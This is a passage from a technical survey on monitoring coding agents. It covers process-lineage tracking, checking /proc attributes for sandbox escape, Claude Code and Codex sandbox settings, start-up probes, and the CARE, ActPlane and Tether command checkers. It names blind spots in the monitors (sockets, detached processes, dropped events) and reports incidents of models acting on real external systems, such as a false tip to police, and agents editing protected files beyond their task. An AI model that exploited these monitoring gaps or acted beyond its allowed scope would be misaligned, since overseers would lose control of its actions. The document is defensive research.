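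The test shows that the rules work on a chain designed in advance, but it doesn't measure how many harmless processes they would mark on a busy machine. If the agent edits the date function and a backup program then reads the file, the backup program becomes marked, and so does every regular file it writes afterwards. A mark therefore shows only that the agent could have influenced a process, not that the agent requested its work. Agent-Warden also doesn't follow requests sent over sockets, a common way to reach a daemon. openEuler lists local sockets among the activity that AcTrail records, which could at least show that the agent contacted the daemon.

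Processes that outlive their tool call can be hard to trace to the agent. When a parent process exits, Linux assigns its surviving children to another process, often the system's service manager. A monitor that looks up the parent only after this reassignment finds the new parent instead of the agent. Recording the parent at the fork avoids this. Agent-Warden tracks descent from the fork, but Cui and colleagues acknowledge that its rule for marking a parent when a child exits can occasionally mark the service manager.

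In AgentSight 0.2.13, `record` stops reading events about five seconds after the agent's main process exits. If the date-parsing agent left a development server running, the trace would contain the server's start but little of what it did later. To record that later activity, an operator needs a monitor that runs independently of the agent.

A process that the agent starts on another machine runs under that machine's kernel. If the agent runs the date test over a remote shell, the local record contains the remote-shell program and the address it contacted, but not the `pytest` process. Linking that process to the agent requires a monitor on the remote machine and an identifier that appears in both records.

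A microVM creates the same division on one physical machine, because the agent's processes run on the guest's kernel. *eBPF-PATROL* (Ghimire, Bhurtel and colleagues, 2025), a kernel monitor for containers and virtual machines, addresses this with a version that operators can build into the virtual machine's image. Containers do not need a separate monitor, because they share the host's kernel.

Finally, the monitor can lose events if it reads too slowly, because the ring buffer fills and new records are dropped. Losing a file event removes one action from the trace, but losing a fork event can detach a whole branch of the process tree, because the child's later events arrive without a known parent. Filtering in the kernel reduces the risk by keeping unrelated events out of the buffer. A monitor should also count the records it drops, so that an operator does not mistake a gap for inactivity.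 AcTrail labels observations as complete, partial, blocked or degraded, and is designed to fail visibly when a required capability is missing.

### General kernel monitors and other operating systems

Operators can also record processes with general security monitors, which predate coding agents. Falco checks system activity against rules for abnormal behaviour, such as attempts to gain higher privileges. Tracee, which Toyoda and colleagues used as their reference sensor, traces system calls and also applies rules to them. Ghimire and colleagues say that both tools detect actions but do not natively block them. They say that Tetragon also supports enforcement but is oriented more towards networking. Tetragon's documentation does show detailed process records, though, so it can supply the kernel data to link to the model's requests.

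None of the three is designed to connect a process to a model's request. Their usual assumptions about suspicious behaviour also fit agents poorly. Tetragon's documentation gives the example of a Node.js application forking a shell, which would be odd for a web server but is routine for a coding agent built on Node.js. An operator would have to rewrite such rules for agents or accept many false alarms. Tetragon's Kubernetes fields are useful, however, if each agent runs in its own pod, because the pod's name then identifies the agent even when part of the lineage is missing.

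A detector written for Linux needs changes to work on macOS or Windows. On macOS, Apple's Endpoint Security framework reports forks, execs and exits to security software that Apple has authorised. North Pole Security's *Linux Telemetry Schema*, which documents the monitoring tool Santa, warns that Santa's Linux and macOS records use different fields and that a query written for one system won't run on the other. Windows creates a process and loads its program in a single operation, and Event Tracing for Windows can report each new process and its parent.

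On macOS and Windows, AgentSight reads the session files that agents save instead of using eBPF. These files show the requested commands and token use, but because the harness produces them, they cannot independently confirm which process ran or with what restrictions. eunomia-bpf notes that agent-controlled logs can be incomplete, disabled or modified. On Windows, developers who run their agents inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux can use AcTrail there, but it then records only the Linux side.

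## Checking whether a command ran inside its sandbox

To detect unsandboxed execution, a monitor has to establish which restrictions applied to each process the agent started. It uses process lineage to find these processes, then compares the kernel's record of each one with the restrictions the sandbox should have imposed. The monitor also needs a record of exemptions, because a difference may come from an exempted command rather than a fault.

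### What Linux records about a process

Linux exposes most of this evidence through `/proc`, a directory of virtual files with a subdirectory for each running process. A monitor needs elevated privileges to read some files about other users' processes.

| Attribute | Where to read it | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespace identifiers | `/proc/PID/ns/` | Whether the process shares the host's view of the network, files, processes and users | What a separate view contains |
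| Control group | `/proc/PID/cgroup` | Which managed group the process belongs to | Which files and addresses it can reach |
| Seccomp state | `Seccomp` in `/proc/PID/status` | Whether a filter on system calls applies | Which calls the filter blocks |
| No-new-privileges flag | `NoNewPrivs` in the same file | Whether the process can gain privileges by starting a program | What its present privileges allow |
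| Security-module label | `/proc/PID/attr/current` | Which AppArmor profile or SELinux context applies | The rules behind that label |
| User and capabilities | `Uid` and `CapEff` in the status file | The account and the administrative powers in force | Whether those powers extend to the host |
| Landlock rules | No file | Nothing | Whether any rules apply |

A namespace identifier looks like `net:[4026531840]`. If a command has the same network identifier as the host, it has no network namespace of its own. A different identifier doesn't prove that the command is isolated. A new network namespace starts with no outside connection, but the software that sets it up can add one. Similarly, a new mount namespace can still include the developer's home directory with write access. The file `/proc/PID/mountinfo` lists the command's mounts and marks the read-only ones.

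Container software normally puts each container's processes in their own control group, so a process in an unexpected group may have started outside its container. Membership in a control group does not by itself restrict which files or network addresses a process can access.

A `Seccomp` value of 0 means no filter applies, 1 means a strict mode that permits only a few system calls, and 2 means at least one filter applies. Child processes inherit the filters and the no-new-privileges flag and cannot remove either. An unprivileged process must set this flag before it can install a seccomp filter or Landlock rules. A process without the flag can still have a filter if a privileged program installed it, as Docker does for its containers. The flag does not identify a sandbox, because many system services set it too.

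On recent versions of Ubuntu, bubblewrap needs an AppArmor profile before it can create namespaces. Anthropic notes that this profile covers only bubblewrap, not the commands it runs. A monitor that looked for the profile on a sandboxed `pytest` process would raise a false alarm.

Capabilities divide the administrator's powers into parts, such as changing network settings, and apply only within the process's user namespace. A command with every capability in its own user namespace can still have only the developer's ordinary access to the host, so a monitor should read `CapEff` together with the user namespace identifier.

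Landlock is the hardest restriction to confirm. No `/proc` file shows whether Landlock applies to a process or which paths its rules allow. A monitor can instead record successful calls to `landlock_restrict_self`, which applies the rules, and track each calling process's descendants, which inherit them. Since version 6.15, Linux can also write Landlock denials to its audit log, but by default it stops logging them once the restricted process starts another program. If a launcher applies Landlock and then starts `pytest` without requesting further logging, the log will omit `pytest`'s denials.

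The program that applies the restrictions can keep its own record. *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, CrowdStrike's account of its own systems, describes a supervisor that applies Landlock on Linux or Seatbelt on macOS before any agent code runs. The supervisor stays outside the sandbox and writes each enforcement decision to a log that the agent cannot modify. If it cannot load its configuration, the run stops. This kind of log can confirm Landlock restrictions that `/proc` does not show.

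A record of a refusal is stronger evidence than an attribute, because it shows a restriction taking effect. Red Hat gives examples from OpenShell, an open-source agent runtime that combines Landlock, seccomp and a network namespace. One log line records that OpenShell blocked process 43, which was running Claude Code, from connecting to GitHub, and gives the reason. A monitor can use the PID to find that process in the process tree. A process that attempts nothing forbidden produces no such line, even if its sandbox works.

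### The equivalents on macOS

macOS has no `/proc` directory, and Apple does not document a way to read the Seatbelt profile of a running process. An undocumented function, `sandbox_check`, can report whether a process is in a sandbox, but Apple could change it without notice.

A more dependable method is to record how the command starts. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs commands on macOS through `sandbox-exec` with a Seatbelt profile. An Endpoint Security monitor can record `sandbox-exec` and its arguments, then the command that replaces it in the same process. Child processes inherit the profile, so the monitor can identify other sandboxed processes by tracking the command's descendants. It still has to compare the profile's contents with the intended policy, because `sandbox-exec` also accepts very permissive profiles.

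macOS provides the user ID, as Linux does, but has no direct counterparts to namespaces, control groups, seccomp or the no-new-privileges flag, so a Linux rule cannot be translated field by field.

### The detection rule

The rule compares each process with an expected sandbox profile, a list of the attributes that kind of process should have. The operator should write this list separately from the harness's settings. If the monitor copied the profile from those settings, any mistake in them would also appear in the profile, and the comparison would not detect it.

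The monitor needs different profiles for different kinds of process. Anthropic says Claude Code starts hooks, local tool servers, language servers, plugin monitors and the status-line command with the developer's full access. These processes all descend from the harness, so if the monitor checked for a sandbox around every descendant, it would raise an alarm for each of them.

A monitor also has to treat the launcher separately from the command, because the launcher starts outside the sandbox it builds. In the date-parsing example, the harness starts bubblewrap, which creates the namespaces and then starts `pytest`. Codex adds a sandbox helper, which starts bubblewrap and, according to OpenAI, executes again in an inner step before the command. A monitor that tested the first program in this sequence would report every command as unsandboxed.

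In pseudocode, the rule is:

```
when a process in the agent's lineage starts a program:

    if the program is an approved sandbox launcher:
        wait for the command that it launches, and judge that

    expected = profile for this kind of process in this session
    observed = attributes captured as the program started

    for each missing attribute that a child inherits:
        use the parent's value, unless a recorded event changed it

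    if every expected attribute is known and matches:
        result = CONTAINED
    else if an exemption covers this command, session and time:
        result = EXEMPTED, with a reference to the exemption
    else:
        result = UNEXPLAINED, with the differing or missing attributes
```

An "unexplained" result means that the monitor either detected the wrong attributes or could not detect enough of them. An operator should treat the first case as a probable sandbox failure and the second as a gap in the monitoring, so the result needs to indicate which one occurred.

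"Contained" means only that the process matched the profile. If the profile requires only a separate network namespace, a process can match it and still reach the internet through that namespace.

### A worked example

Suppose the harness has PID 4100 and runs on a host whose network namespace is 1001 (real identifiers are longer). The profile for the model's shell commands requires a network namespace other than 1001, a seccomp value of 2 and a no-new-privileges value of 1. Any other namespace is acceptable because bubblewrap can create a new one for every command. The operator has exempted `docker compose` commands.

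| PID | Parent | Program | Network namespace | Seccomp | No new privileges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4310 | 4100 | `bwrap` | 1001 | 0 | 0 | launcher |
| 4311 | 4310 | `pytest tests/test_dates.py` | 2007 | 2 | 1 | contained |
| 4312 | 4311 | `git` | not read | not read | not read | contained, by inheritance |
| 4320 | 4100 | `docker compose up -d` | 1001 | 0 | 0 | exempted |
| 4330 | 4100 | `pytest tests/test_db.py` | 1001 | 0 | 0 | unexplained |
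| 4331 | 4330 | `sh` | not read | not read | not read | unexplained |

The `git` process, 4312, ran for three milliseconds. The monitor tried to read its attributes 20 milliseconds after receiving its start event, but the process had exited and its `/proc` directory was gone. Its parent, 4311, was contained, so `git` must have inherited the parent's seccomp filter and no-new-privileges flag, which it could not remove. It also had the parent's namespaces unless one of the two processes changed them, and a kernel monitor can record the system calls that do this. If the monitor recorded no such call and lost no events, it can classify `git` as contained and mark the result as inferred. OpenAI describes the same inheritance in Codex, where a command's restrictions pass to all its descendants.

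The `sh` process, 4331, also exited too soon for the monitor to check it. Its parent had no sandbox to pass on, but `sh` could have acquired its own restrictions before exiting, so the monitor can't tell whether it ran sandboxed.

Capturing the attributes inside the kernel avoids most of these gaps. An eBPF program attached to the exec call can copy the namespace identifiers, seccomp state and flag into the event before the new program runs. If a monitor has to read `/proc` afterwards, it should also compare the process's start time with the event, because Linux reuses PIDs.

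The exemption for process 4320 covers only the Docker client. The client uses a background service to start the containers, which run outside the agent's process tree. The operator needs a separate profile for them.

Process 4330 requires investigation. The agent may have retried the database test outside the sandbox with a developer's approval. If the monitor finds that approval in the harness's log, the result changes to exempted. An ordinary rule that allows `pytest` is harder to classify because in Claude Code it also approves an unsandboxed retry, so an operator has to decide beforehand whether it counts as an exemption. It is safer to require an exemption that explicitly permits execution outside the sandbox, since the developer may not have meant the rule to cover unsandboxed retries.

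### How Claude Code and Codex apply their sandboxes

The two products differ in their defaults, their exceptions and their behaviour when a sandbox cannot start. The table is based on Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Default for local commands | No sandbox | Sandbox on, with writes limited to the workspace and no network |
| Linux | Bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | Bubblewrap and seccomp |
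| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Native Windows | No sandbox | A Windows sandbox |
| Ways to run a command outside | Excluded commands and unsandboxed retries | Command rules, approved requests and full-access mode |
| When the sandbox cannot start | Commands run without it, unless the operator requires Claude Code to exit | A startup warning, with a bundled copy of bubblewrap as a fallback |
| Log export | Off by default | Off by default |

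An auditor needs to know exactly what each setting does before using it to define the expected profile or explain a departure from it. In Claude Code, for example, the seccomp filter blocks a type of local socket and is optional. On a machine without the filter, a command in a working sandbox can have a seccomp value of 0. The process in the worked example would then fail a check for a nonzero value, even though Claude Code's documentation does not support that check.

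Anthropic's `filesystem.disabled` setting also lets operators turn off file isolation while keeping network isolation. A command then has a separate network namespace but unrestricted write access to the developer's files. A monitor that checks only the network namespace would classify the command as contained.

Exclusions in Claude Code match the text of the whole command line. With an exclusion for `docker compose *`, the line `npm ci && docker compose build` stays in the sandbox unless another entry covers `npm ci`. A script that calls Docker internally does not match either. The monitor therefore has to check exclusions against the original tool call, not the process name. If the tool call was `make start` and a `docker` process ran outside the sandbox, this exclusion does not explain it.

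When Claude Code tries to rerun a command outside the sandbox, the tool call includes a parameter named `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`. This parameter is a good signal to audit, but it shows only a request to leave the sandbox. If the operator has set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false, Claude Code ignores the parameter and runs the command inside the sandbox. Operators who allow these retries can add a rule that prompts a person whenever the parameter appears in a Bash call, even in the mode that otherwise skips permission prompts.

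To require a sandbox, an operator must also change both `enabled`, which turns the sandbox on, and `failIfUnavailable`, which makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox cannot start. Even with retries disabled, excluded commands still run outside the sandbox, as do most commands that a developer types at the shell prompt. These typed commands need their own entry in the exemption record.

Claude Code can export its events through OpenTelemetry, a common format for logs and measurements. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the events include the text of shell commands only if an operator enables telemetry, chooses a log exporter and sets `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`. Without that last setting, a monitor may detect a shell call but be unable to match its text to an exclusion. Administrators can fix the log's destination centrally, but developers can still switch off the exporter unless administrators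 fix that setting too.

Codex has two systems of settings, and only one applies in a session. The older one uses the modes `read-only`, `workspace-write` and `danger-full-access`. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system of named profiles, still in beta, with built-in profiles that correspond to the older modes. If any active configuration file contains the `sandbox_mode` setting, Codex uses the older system and ignores the default profile. An auditor could read a strict profile in one file and miss a `sandbox_mode` line in another that causes Codex to ignore that profile.

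In Codex, a person or a reviewing model can approve a single request to run a command outside the sandbox. Codex exports an event for each tool decision, recording the outcome and whether it came from the configuration or the user, which makes this event the natural source for the exemption record. Codex sends events in batches and any remaining ones at shutdown, so a session that ends abruptly could lose its last events. A missing approval near the end of such a session is therefore weak evidence that nobody approved the command.

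OpenAI combines the two kinds of record in its own operations. When endpoint security software flags unusual activity by Codex, Codex's logs show the original request, the approvals, the tool results and the network decisions.

Codex's warning about missing bubblewrap also appears if bubblewrap cannot create a user namespace. OpenAI doesn't document whether later commands run or fail after this warning, so operators should test this on each type of machine. OpenAI does say that Codex rejects sandboxed shell commands on WSL1, the older version of Windows Subsystem for Linux.

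*Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in August, version 0.149.0 removed the `untrusted` approval policy, which had prompted for commands even when the sandbox would contain them. Sessions that still request this policy now stop with an error. *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (Crosley, 2026) also reports the removal and lists `on-request`, `never` and a more detailed policy as the remaining choices. Under `on-request`, a command that stays inside the sandbox usually produces no prompt, so the absence of an approval no longer suggests that anything went wrong.

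### Why configuration is weak evidence

A configuration file specifies the intended restrictions, but whether they take effect also depends on the software version, other settings and the machine.

Vaughan describes a change of this kind in Codex 0.150.0. Earlier versions on Linux and Windows allowed access to some paths when the sandbox could not evaluate the rule for them. The new version blocks those paths, so the same settings could give different access after the upgrade. In Claude Code before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could re-enable unsandboxed retries that a developer had disabled in their own settings. An audit record should therefore include the product version.

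Software faults can also remove a restriction after a session has started correctly. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* lists a fix for permission updates and child threads that lost their existing sandbox restrictions. An auditor who read only the configuration would have seen the intended policy. A monitor that checked each new process could have detected the loss if its profile included the missing restriction.

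In Claude Code, the mode that skips permission prompts lets sandboxed commands reach hosts outside the list of permitted domains, unless the operator has turned on a strict list. The command still runs in the sandbox with its own network namespace, but Claude Code's proxy forwards its connections to those hosts.

Anthropic has reported serious failures at the network boundary. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four security tests in which Claude models affected real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environments to the internet. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers other unintended actions that models took on real websites. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

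In one of the October cases, Philadelphia police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting an action that had affected one of their websites, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

These were network-boundary failures. They are not evidence that a shell process started without its seccomp filter or file restrictions, and the detection rule might have classified every process involved as contained. The September cases show that an environment's connections need testing even when it is described as closed. A closed-network test does not apply when an evaluation needs some internet access, as in October. The monitor should instead compare each outgoing connection with a list of permitted destinations and raise an alarm at the first one not on the list.

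### The start-up probe

A start-up probe tests the sandbox boundary directly. The operator attempts a harmless action that the sandbox must block, and starts the agent only if the action is blocked. Toyoda and colleagues used such a probe before each guardscope run.

Codex performs a more limited check. OpenAI says that Codex runs bubblewrap with new user and network namespaces before executing commands, and warns the user if this fails. This tests whether bubblewrap can create the namespaces, but it cannot reveal a policy that permits too much because it does not attempt a forbidden action.

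Anthropic suggests testing Claude Code's sandbox by asking Claude to create a file named `sandbox-probe` in the home directory. The request has to go through Claude because a command typed at the shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox. If Claude asks to retry outside the sandbox, the user should decline. If the file appears even though the home directory is not a permitted location, the sandbox is not working as intended.

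An automated version needs controls, because an action can fail for reasons unrelated to the sandbox. A connection to a test server fails if the server is switched off, for example. For the date-parsing project, an operator could use four steps:

The check starts with a connection to the operator's test server from outside the sandbox, which must succeed. A command inside the sandbox then creates a file in the project directory, which must also succeed. Next, a command inside the sandbox tries to create a file in a forbidden directory. This must fail, and the file must be absent. Finally, a command inside the sandbox tries to connect to the test server. This must fail, and the server's log must show no connection.

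Start the agent only if all four results are correct.
```

The first two steps show that the server is available and that commands can run in the sandbox, so failures in steps three and four are much more likely to come from the sandbox. The operator should check the results from outside the sandbox by looking for the file and reading the server's log. The operator should also confirm that any denial reached the monitor, since the sandbox might work while the monitor records nothing.

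The probe must use the same route, settings and permission mode as the agent's real commands. The `codex sandbox` command runs a chosen program inside Codex's sandbox without involving the model. This makes the test repeatable, but the result applies to a session only if both use the same policy. In Claude Code, a connection to an unlisted host may produce a prompt instead of a refusal, so an unattended probe should run with the strict list of domains if the real session will also use it.

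A successful probe covers only the actions it attempted, at the time it ran. Testing one forbidden directory does not test every path, and blocking a shell command does not show whether hooks or tool servers that run elsewhere are contained. The rules can also change after the probe, since Claude Code applies edits to its lists of permitted paths during a session. Operators can repeat the probe after each settings or version change, and at intervals during a long run. If a later probe fails, they should stop the agent and treat all commands since the last successful probe as unexplained, even those the process check had classified as contained.

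## Judging a shell command by its text and by its effects

Checking a process's restrictions reveals little when the operator has exempted the command from the sandbox. In the worked example, `docker compose up -d` received the result "exempted", which shows that someone authorised the command but not whether it did any harm. A monitor has to judge such a command by its text or its effects, and three research systems from 2026 do this in different ways. CARE reads the text before the command runs, ActPlane follows the effects in the kernel while it runs, and Tether runs the command on a disposable copy of the files and inspects the result.

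### Reading the command before it runs

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that sits between the agent and the shell and decides on one command at a time. The checker receives the command's text and some information about paths, such as the project directory and the targets of symbolic links, but not the user's request or any earlier command.

CARE first rewrites the command into a standard form without executing anything. It removes outer wrappers, simplifies the quoting and decodes encoded text. It then scores four kinds of evidence from 0 to 1. The table shows the scores for `rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/`, a harmless command that copies build files to another machine.

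| Evidence | What CARE examines | Weight | Score for `rsync` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The command's name and options | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| Paths | The files it names, and whether it reads or writes them | 0.3 | 0 |
| Patterns | Matches with 139 rules for risky commands | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Structure | Pipes, substitutions and similar constructs | 0.1 | 0 |

The meaning score comes from a list of about 250 command names. `ls` scores 0, `sudo` scores 0.75, and a name missing from the list scores 0.35. Reading a system file under `/etc` normally gets a path score of 0.10, and writing one gets 0.70. Reading or writing a file that holds credentials gets at least 0.85. Most of the pattern rules come from two public catalogues of attack techniques, and these rules carry more weight than the 16 that Liu and colleagues wrote.

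The weighted sum for the `rsync` command is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345. CARE allows commands that score below 0.15 and denies those that score 0.35 or more. A score in between, like this one, produces a warning, which CARE resolves in its last stage. That stage denies the command at once if the evidence includes a confident match with a catalogue rule, a high score for a dangerous kind of command, or access to a protected path. Otherwise it passes the command and the evidence to a language model, with instructions to answer "dangerous" when unsure. The model classified the `rsync` command as safe, and CARE allowed it.

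### How accurate the text check was

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands that they had not used for tuning. The 220 dangerous ones came mostly from security test suites, and the 329 harmless ones mostly from a public collection of everyday commands. CARE denied 167 of the dangerous commands (75.91%) and three of the harmless ones (0.91%). Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of denials that were correct, was 85.64%.

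The paper reports 12 baselines, but the 12 methods it compares include two versions of CARE and a run with no guard. Of the nine rivals, a language model that judged every command had the best F1 score, 73.09%. Granite Guardian, a safety classifier from IBM, detected more dangerous commands than CARE (82.27%) but also denied 45.90% of the harmless ones. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Liu and colleagues built their own approximations of two rivals, and three others are classifiers for harmful text that were not designed for shell commands.

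The language model in CARE's last stage contributed little on this test. Without it, CARE detected the same number of dangerous commands and denied six harmless ones instead of three. Changing the thresholds had a much larger effect. Lowering the warning threshold from 0.15 to 0.10, with warnings counted as denials, raised detection to 96.82% and false positives to 23.10%.

CARE did worse on commands from other sources. It denied between 8.13% and 13.04% of the harmless commands in three further tests, although Liu and colleagues had deliberately included harmless commands that look dangerous. The published scores imply that CARE detected 41 of 69 dangerous commands in one of these tests and 66 of 123 in another. In the latter test, a simple list of 22 text patterns had a better F1 score than CARE.

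In a separate test, a model wrote 600 commands in response to harmful requests, and Liu and colleagues used a container to run the commands that each guard allowed. With no guard, 74.83% of the 600 ran successfully. The share fell to 52.50% with full CARE and to 37.33% with CARE's language model removed. Full CARE stopped fewer commands because its language model approved some that the fixed rules had flagged. The same model had written the commands, which may explain why it approved them. An operator who cares more about stopping harmful commands than about avoiding unnecessary refusals would do better to run CARE without the model.

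Most denials can be false alarms even when the false-positive rate is low, because dangerous commands are rare in ordinary work. Liu and colleagues give the example of 10,000 commands, 100 of them dangerous. At the rates from the main test, CARE would stop 76 of the dangerous commands and deny about 90 harmless ones, so more than half of its denials would be wrong. If the false-positive rate were 8.13%, CARE would deny about 805 harmless commands, and fewer than one denial in ten would be correct.

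### Why the text does not settle what a command does

Better rules could fix some of CARE's errors, but others arise because a command's text does not determine its effects. Before a shell runs a command, it replaces variables with their values, wildcards with matching file names, and embedded commands with their output. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) calls this process word expansion and notes that it can easily produce more or fewer arguments than the command's author expected. For example, `rm $OLD_FILES` deletes whatever files the variable lists when the command runs, and the text doesn't show which files those are.

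A checker that knows every argument to a command still needs to know what the program does with them. *Caruca* (2025) describes this requirement for Shseer, a tool that predicts how a shell script will change the file system. Shseer needs a complete specification of each command's preconditions and effects. Someone can write this specification for `cp`, but no fixed specification can cover `pytest`, because its effects depend on the project's code.

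If CARE's list has no entry for `pytest`, then `pytest tests/test_dates.py` scores 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, and CARE allows it whatever the test file contains. Liu and colleagues also exclude harm that builds up over several commands, because CARE judges each command alone. They recommend using CARE alongside a sandbox rather than in place of one.

### Following effects in the kernel

ActPlane, the kernel-level policy system mentioned earlier, does not need to predict what a program will do. It checks operations as they reach the kernel and remembers earlier ones, so it can enforce rules that depend on order. The following rule adapts one of its published examples to the date-parsing project:

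```
kill exec "git" "commit"
  if AGENT unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
  since write "**/*.py"
  because "Run pytest before committing."
```

The rule applies to the agent and the processes it starts. It forbids `git commit` unless `pytest` has succeeded since the last change to a Python file. No single event shows whether the agent has complied, so ActPlane has to record the edits and test results. The last line is the explanation the agent receives if the rule blocks a commit.

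To follow data, ActPlane uses information-flow labels, which are tags that record where information may have come from. Suppose the file `.env` contains passwords and a rule forbids sending its contents over the network. ActPlane attaches a label to the file, and the following sequence shows how the label moves:

1. A process reads `.env` and receives the file's label.
2. The process writes `notes.txt`, and the label passes to that file.
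3. Another process reads `notes.txt` and receives the label too.
4. The second process tries to connect to an outside server. ActPlane finds the label and applies the rule.

Child processes inherit labels too. Like Agent-Warden's marks, labels apply to whole files and processes and show only possible influence, so `notes.txt` might contain nothing from `.env`. Labels are normally permanent, and over a long session they can spread to so many files that ActPlane restricts harmless work.

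An ActPlane rule can have one of three effects. "Notify" lets the operation proceed and sends the agent a message. "Block" refuses the operation before it happens. "Kill" terminates the process after the operation. When a coding agent translated 607 instructions from real projects into ActPlane rules, 66% of the resulting clauses used notify, 29% used block and 5% used kill. Most project instructions tell an agent how to work rather than forbid something dangerous, which is consistent with the high share of notify clauses.

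Zheng, Wu and colleagues let agents write these rules because the instructions alone are often too vague to enforce. For example, "Run the full test suite" does not specify a command. Among the instructions with effects a system could observe, 73.6% required knowledge of the project or the current task. An agent can add rules for itself and its subagents, but it cannot weaken rules that a person or a higher-level agent loaded before it started.

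### The test of 38 rules

To test ActPlane, Zheng, Wu and colleagues selected 38 rules from 15 projects. For each rule, a coding agent produced five traces, or sequences of actions. Three broke the rule and two complied, giving 114 violating and 76 compliant traces in total. A different agent, which did not see the traces, translated the rules for each system under test. The researchers then replayed every trace and let the tested agent continue for up to five more tool calls.

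ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. Three methods that examine only tool calls detected between 34% and 40%: a language model that reviewed each call, a set of text patterns, and FIDES, which tracks information flow between tools. All the systems performed about equally well when a tool call broke the rule directly. ActPlane's advantage came from violations inside programs that a tool call had started, where the call's text gave little indication of the effect.

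ActPlane also raised 18 false positives among the 76 compliant traces, a rate of 23.7%. The three tool-level methods raised between 24 and 28. The agent that translated the rules caused 17 of ActPlane's 18 false positives by writing rules that were too broad. The scoring also counted unnecessary warnings as false positives, so not every error stopped harmless work. Violations made up 60% of the test, so an operator whose agents rarely break rules would find that a much larger share of alerts were false.

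Detection improved to 94.7% after the translating agent revised its rules once. However, the agent had received evidence from the missed traces before revising, and the researchers retested the rules on those same traces. The result shows that operators can repair a rule after a known failure, but not how well the revised rules would detect new violations.

When ActPlane gave the agent only a generic refusal, without an explanation, detection barely changed, at 75.4%, but the agent moved towards compliance much less often. The agent did so after 31.4% of detected violations (27 of 86), compared with 97.7% (86 of 88) when ActPlane gave explanations.

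The size of this difference depends partly on the scoring. A language model graded each trace as a success or failure, under instructions to check whether the agent had become aware of the violation. A generic refusal makes that criterion harder to meet, even if the refusal prevents the harm. The test therefore supports explaining refusals to an agent, but it does not show that unexplained refusals fail to protect the machine.

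A second test used 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks designed to require an unsafe action. Without ActPlane, the agent completed the unsafe action in 106 tasks. With rules generated from the task descriptions, ActPlane stopped 78 of those actions. Some of the remaining 28 involved harmful messages or file contents, which its rules do not check, and others took effect inside a separate service. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

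### Running the command on a disposable copy

ActPlane checks each operation as the command attempts it, so a command may already have changed several files before a rule stops it. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) avoids this by running every command in a temporary layer over the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer. Tether records the command's system calls and routes its network traffic through a proxy, which holds each request until Tether has made a decision.

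Tether translates these records into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. It compares the actions with the policy and updates the labels on the affected files. If the policy permits all the actions, Tether applies the changes to the real files; otherwise, it discards the layer.

Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that may read a company inventory, `data/servers.csv`, but must not send it to an outside site. The agent may upload a status report, `scratch/report.txt`, to GitHub. The inventory starts out labeled "sensitive" and the report "public", and the policy permits uploads only from public files.

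| Step | Command | Action that Tether infers | Report's label afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload the report | Upload from the report to GitHub | public | allowed |
| 2 | Copy the inventory over the report | Copy from the inventory to the report | sensitive | allowed |
| 3 | Upload the report again | Upload from the report to GitHub | sensitive | refused |

The agent uses the same command in steps 1 and 3, so neither a checker that reads each command in isolation nor a fixed list of permitted sites would distinguish them. Tether blocks the second upload because the label has changed. The label would also follow the inventory through any number of intermediate copies, while a report copied from a public template could still be uploaded.

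Tether also labels the model's context, the text the model has received so far. If a command prints a sensitive file to the terminal, the context becomes sensitive, and files the agent writes afterwards can inherit the label. Copying one file directly to another does not change the context's label, because the model never receives the contents. This helps Tether avoid restricting an agent that has only moved a sensitive file.

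Like ActPlane, Tether has to account for information flow that may not have occurred. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first. A text search across the whole disk can therefore cause a false alarm, because the search program opens secret files even if it prints nothing from them.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved, for example, that no permitted sequence of actions can bring secret data into the model's context if none was there at the start. The proof covers the actions that Tether infers, so it protects real files only if those inferences are correct. To test the inferences, they generated random file operations and had an adversarial agent attempt forbidden actions. They fixed the faults this revealed, and by the third version,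 none of the agent's attempts succeeded in a test of ten tasks.

### What 100% recall covers

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two collections of coding and administration tasks. Tether stopped all 344 in-scope harmful runs, but it also interrupted 2.3% of the harmless runs in one collection (5 of 218) and 5.0% in the other (69 of 1,372).

Sistla and colleagues consider 57 of these 74 interruptions correct refusals, though they suggest that a later version could ask the user instead. In 50 of them, the agent had edited a protected file although its task did not call for it, and in seven it had contacted an undeclared site. The other 17 interruptions came from commands, such as broad searches, that opened sensitive files.

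On the same runs, Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model reviews commands, stopped 91.6% of the harmful runs and interrupted 9.7% of the harmless ones with its default instructions. When it also received Tether's policy, it stopped 89.2% and interrupted 3.5%, fewer than Tether's overall 4.7%. Tether did better on detection, but only for the kinds of run it can analyse.

A run counted as in scope only if the researchers could replay it from start to finish, all its actions ran in the foreground, and Tether could record and interpret them all. This excluded runs that used background services or databases, as well as harm that depends on meaning, such as a damaging change to code the agent had permission to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs in one collection and 22.1% in the other require some judgement of content, which no policy of this kind can provide. The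 100% figure therefore does not mean Tether would stop every harmful run.

The researchers found that Tether could intercept many of the excluded runs under a stricter policy that forbids background processes and database connections. They do not report how much harmless work this policy would stop, but it could be a lot, because many development projects need a database or a local server.

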